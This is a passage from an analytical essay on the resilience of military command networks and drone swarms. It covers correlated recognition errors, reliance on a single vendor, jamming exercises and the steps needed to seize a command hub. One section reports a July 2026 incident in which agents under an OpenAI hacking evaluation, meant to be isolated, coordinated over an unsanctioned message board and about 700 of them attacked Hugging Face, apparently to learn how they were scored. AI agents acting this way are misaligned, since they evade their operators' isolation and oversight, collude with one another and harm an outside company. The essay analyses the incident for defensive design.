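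Correlated errors would make one model less useful as a check on another. Suppose two recognition models each mistake 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same truck 0.25% of the time. If the second is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. The evidence for correlated errors comes from language models answering test questions, so it may not apply to image recognition on drones, but recognition models trained on similar pictures could have the same problem.

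The Army's purchasing also reduces variety. In July 2025 it combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir, according to U.S. Army (2025). The 60 vendors whose applications run on NGC2 do not restore that variety, because their products sit on the same platform. If 40 applications each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of giving an attacker a way into the platform, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. Having several suppliers makes a force safer when each equips a different part of it, but less safe when they all connect to the same part. Automatic isolation, of the kind the 4th Infantry Division described, is meant to keep a bad application from reaching the rest.

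Trust between organisations can also spread a compromise. CISA (2024), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, reported on an authorised test in which its own team broke into a federal organisation. Outside partners accepted the organisation's users, and the team got into one of those partners too. The network's defenders did not notice the team during the first phase of the test. An intruder could spread in the same way among ten group controllers that accept one another's messages without checking.

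### The Hugging Face incident

All these examples involve a shared product, supplier or connection that somebody could have listed beforehand. In July 2026, separate AI agents started working together through a channel their operators had not intended.

OpenAI was running the agents in an evaluation of their hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

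No hub ordered the attack, and nobody had to compromise the 700 participating agents one at a time. The agents came from one developer and faced the same test, so many had the same reason to join. About 58% took part. The same share of a 1,000-drone force would be about 583 drones, just short of the 600 treated here as decisive. But about 500 agents did not take part, so agents with a common origin do not all act alike.

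This is not a forecast for weapons, because the agents' job was hacking and they ran on computers that turned out to be connected, while a small drone has little computing power and a weak radio. Still, a swarm that coordinates by consensus needs a channel between its members, so its designers cannot rely on isolation. They would have to make sure that no drone can fire without permission from a gate outside the swarm, whatever the drones agree on.

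Central monitoring could have stopped the attack only if somebody had been reading the records at the time and spotted the message board. OpenAI ran all the agents and had access to their records, but it established only on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Central records are still useful for finding out what happened, as METR's investigation shows.

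### Disrupting a hub and commanding it

RAND Europe concluded that the tools for attacking command systems may be better suited to disrupting them than to controlling them, and the Army's exercises with NGC2 broadly fit that view. At Ivy Mass, the Army used 11 cyber red-team units and a dozen high-powered jammers against the 4th Infantry Division. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) found that the opposing force did best when it interfered only partially. When radios went completely dead, soldiers suspected jamming and used equipment that could detect it, but when the network was only slow, they blamed their own equipment and wasted time trying to repair it.

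The published findings concern jamming, so they show that disruption works but not how hard it would be to take control. Disruption may also do less harm than it seems. In an earlier exercise, a squadron lost its connection to the division's cloud under simulated jamming. Its commander told Defense One (2026) that it kept tracking the battle and carrying out its tasks, and that data flowed both ways again once the link returned. A squadron can keep working without the link if it still has officers and a local copy of the battle picture, but drones that wait for a hub to assign their tasks cannot.

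An attacker must complete several steps to command a hub. In an invented example, a foreign attacker has a 20% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of staying unnoticed for long enough, a 25% chance of learning to issue tasks that look genuine and a 40% chance of getting those tasks past the person or system that approves them. Multiplying these gives the 1% used in the model. An attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others, so the steps are not independent and the true figure would be higher than 1%.

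Each flaw Chiulli found would have helped an attacker with one of these steps. Unchecked applications offered ways in, and without a log an intruder could stay unnoticed longer. A disloyal administrator would already have completed the first three steps and would succeed 40% of the time. A separate gate that cut the chance of completing the last step from 40% to 4% would reduce the foreign attacker's overall chance to 0.1% and the administrator's to 4%. Better passwords and code scans would do almost nothing to stop the administrator.

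The public record probably understates the danger of takeover. People notice disruption immediately, but an attacker who controls a hub has good reason to stay hidden until a war. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, waited quietly for months. The lack of a known takeover of a military command system is therefore only weak evidence that takeover is hard.

Ordinary faults would also hide an intruder. At the Army's July exercise in the Mojave Desert, equipment overheated and connections dropped fairly often without enemy interference, and Axios reports that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup. If a hub has 200 innocent faults a month and two caused by an intruder, about 1% of the faults its staff investigate will be the intruder's work, and they will soon expect every fault to be innocent. Practice can help them look harder. According to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney,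 2026), soldiers' reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass, where the Army simulated jamming inside their vehicles.

An enemy who can feed the hub false sensor readings may be able to both disrupt and command it. One convincing deception could misdirect the whole force if a single hub controls it. If ten controllers used their own sensors instead, the enemy would have to deceive six of them, unless they all relied on the same recognition model.
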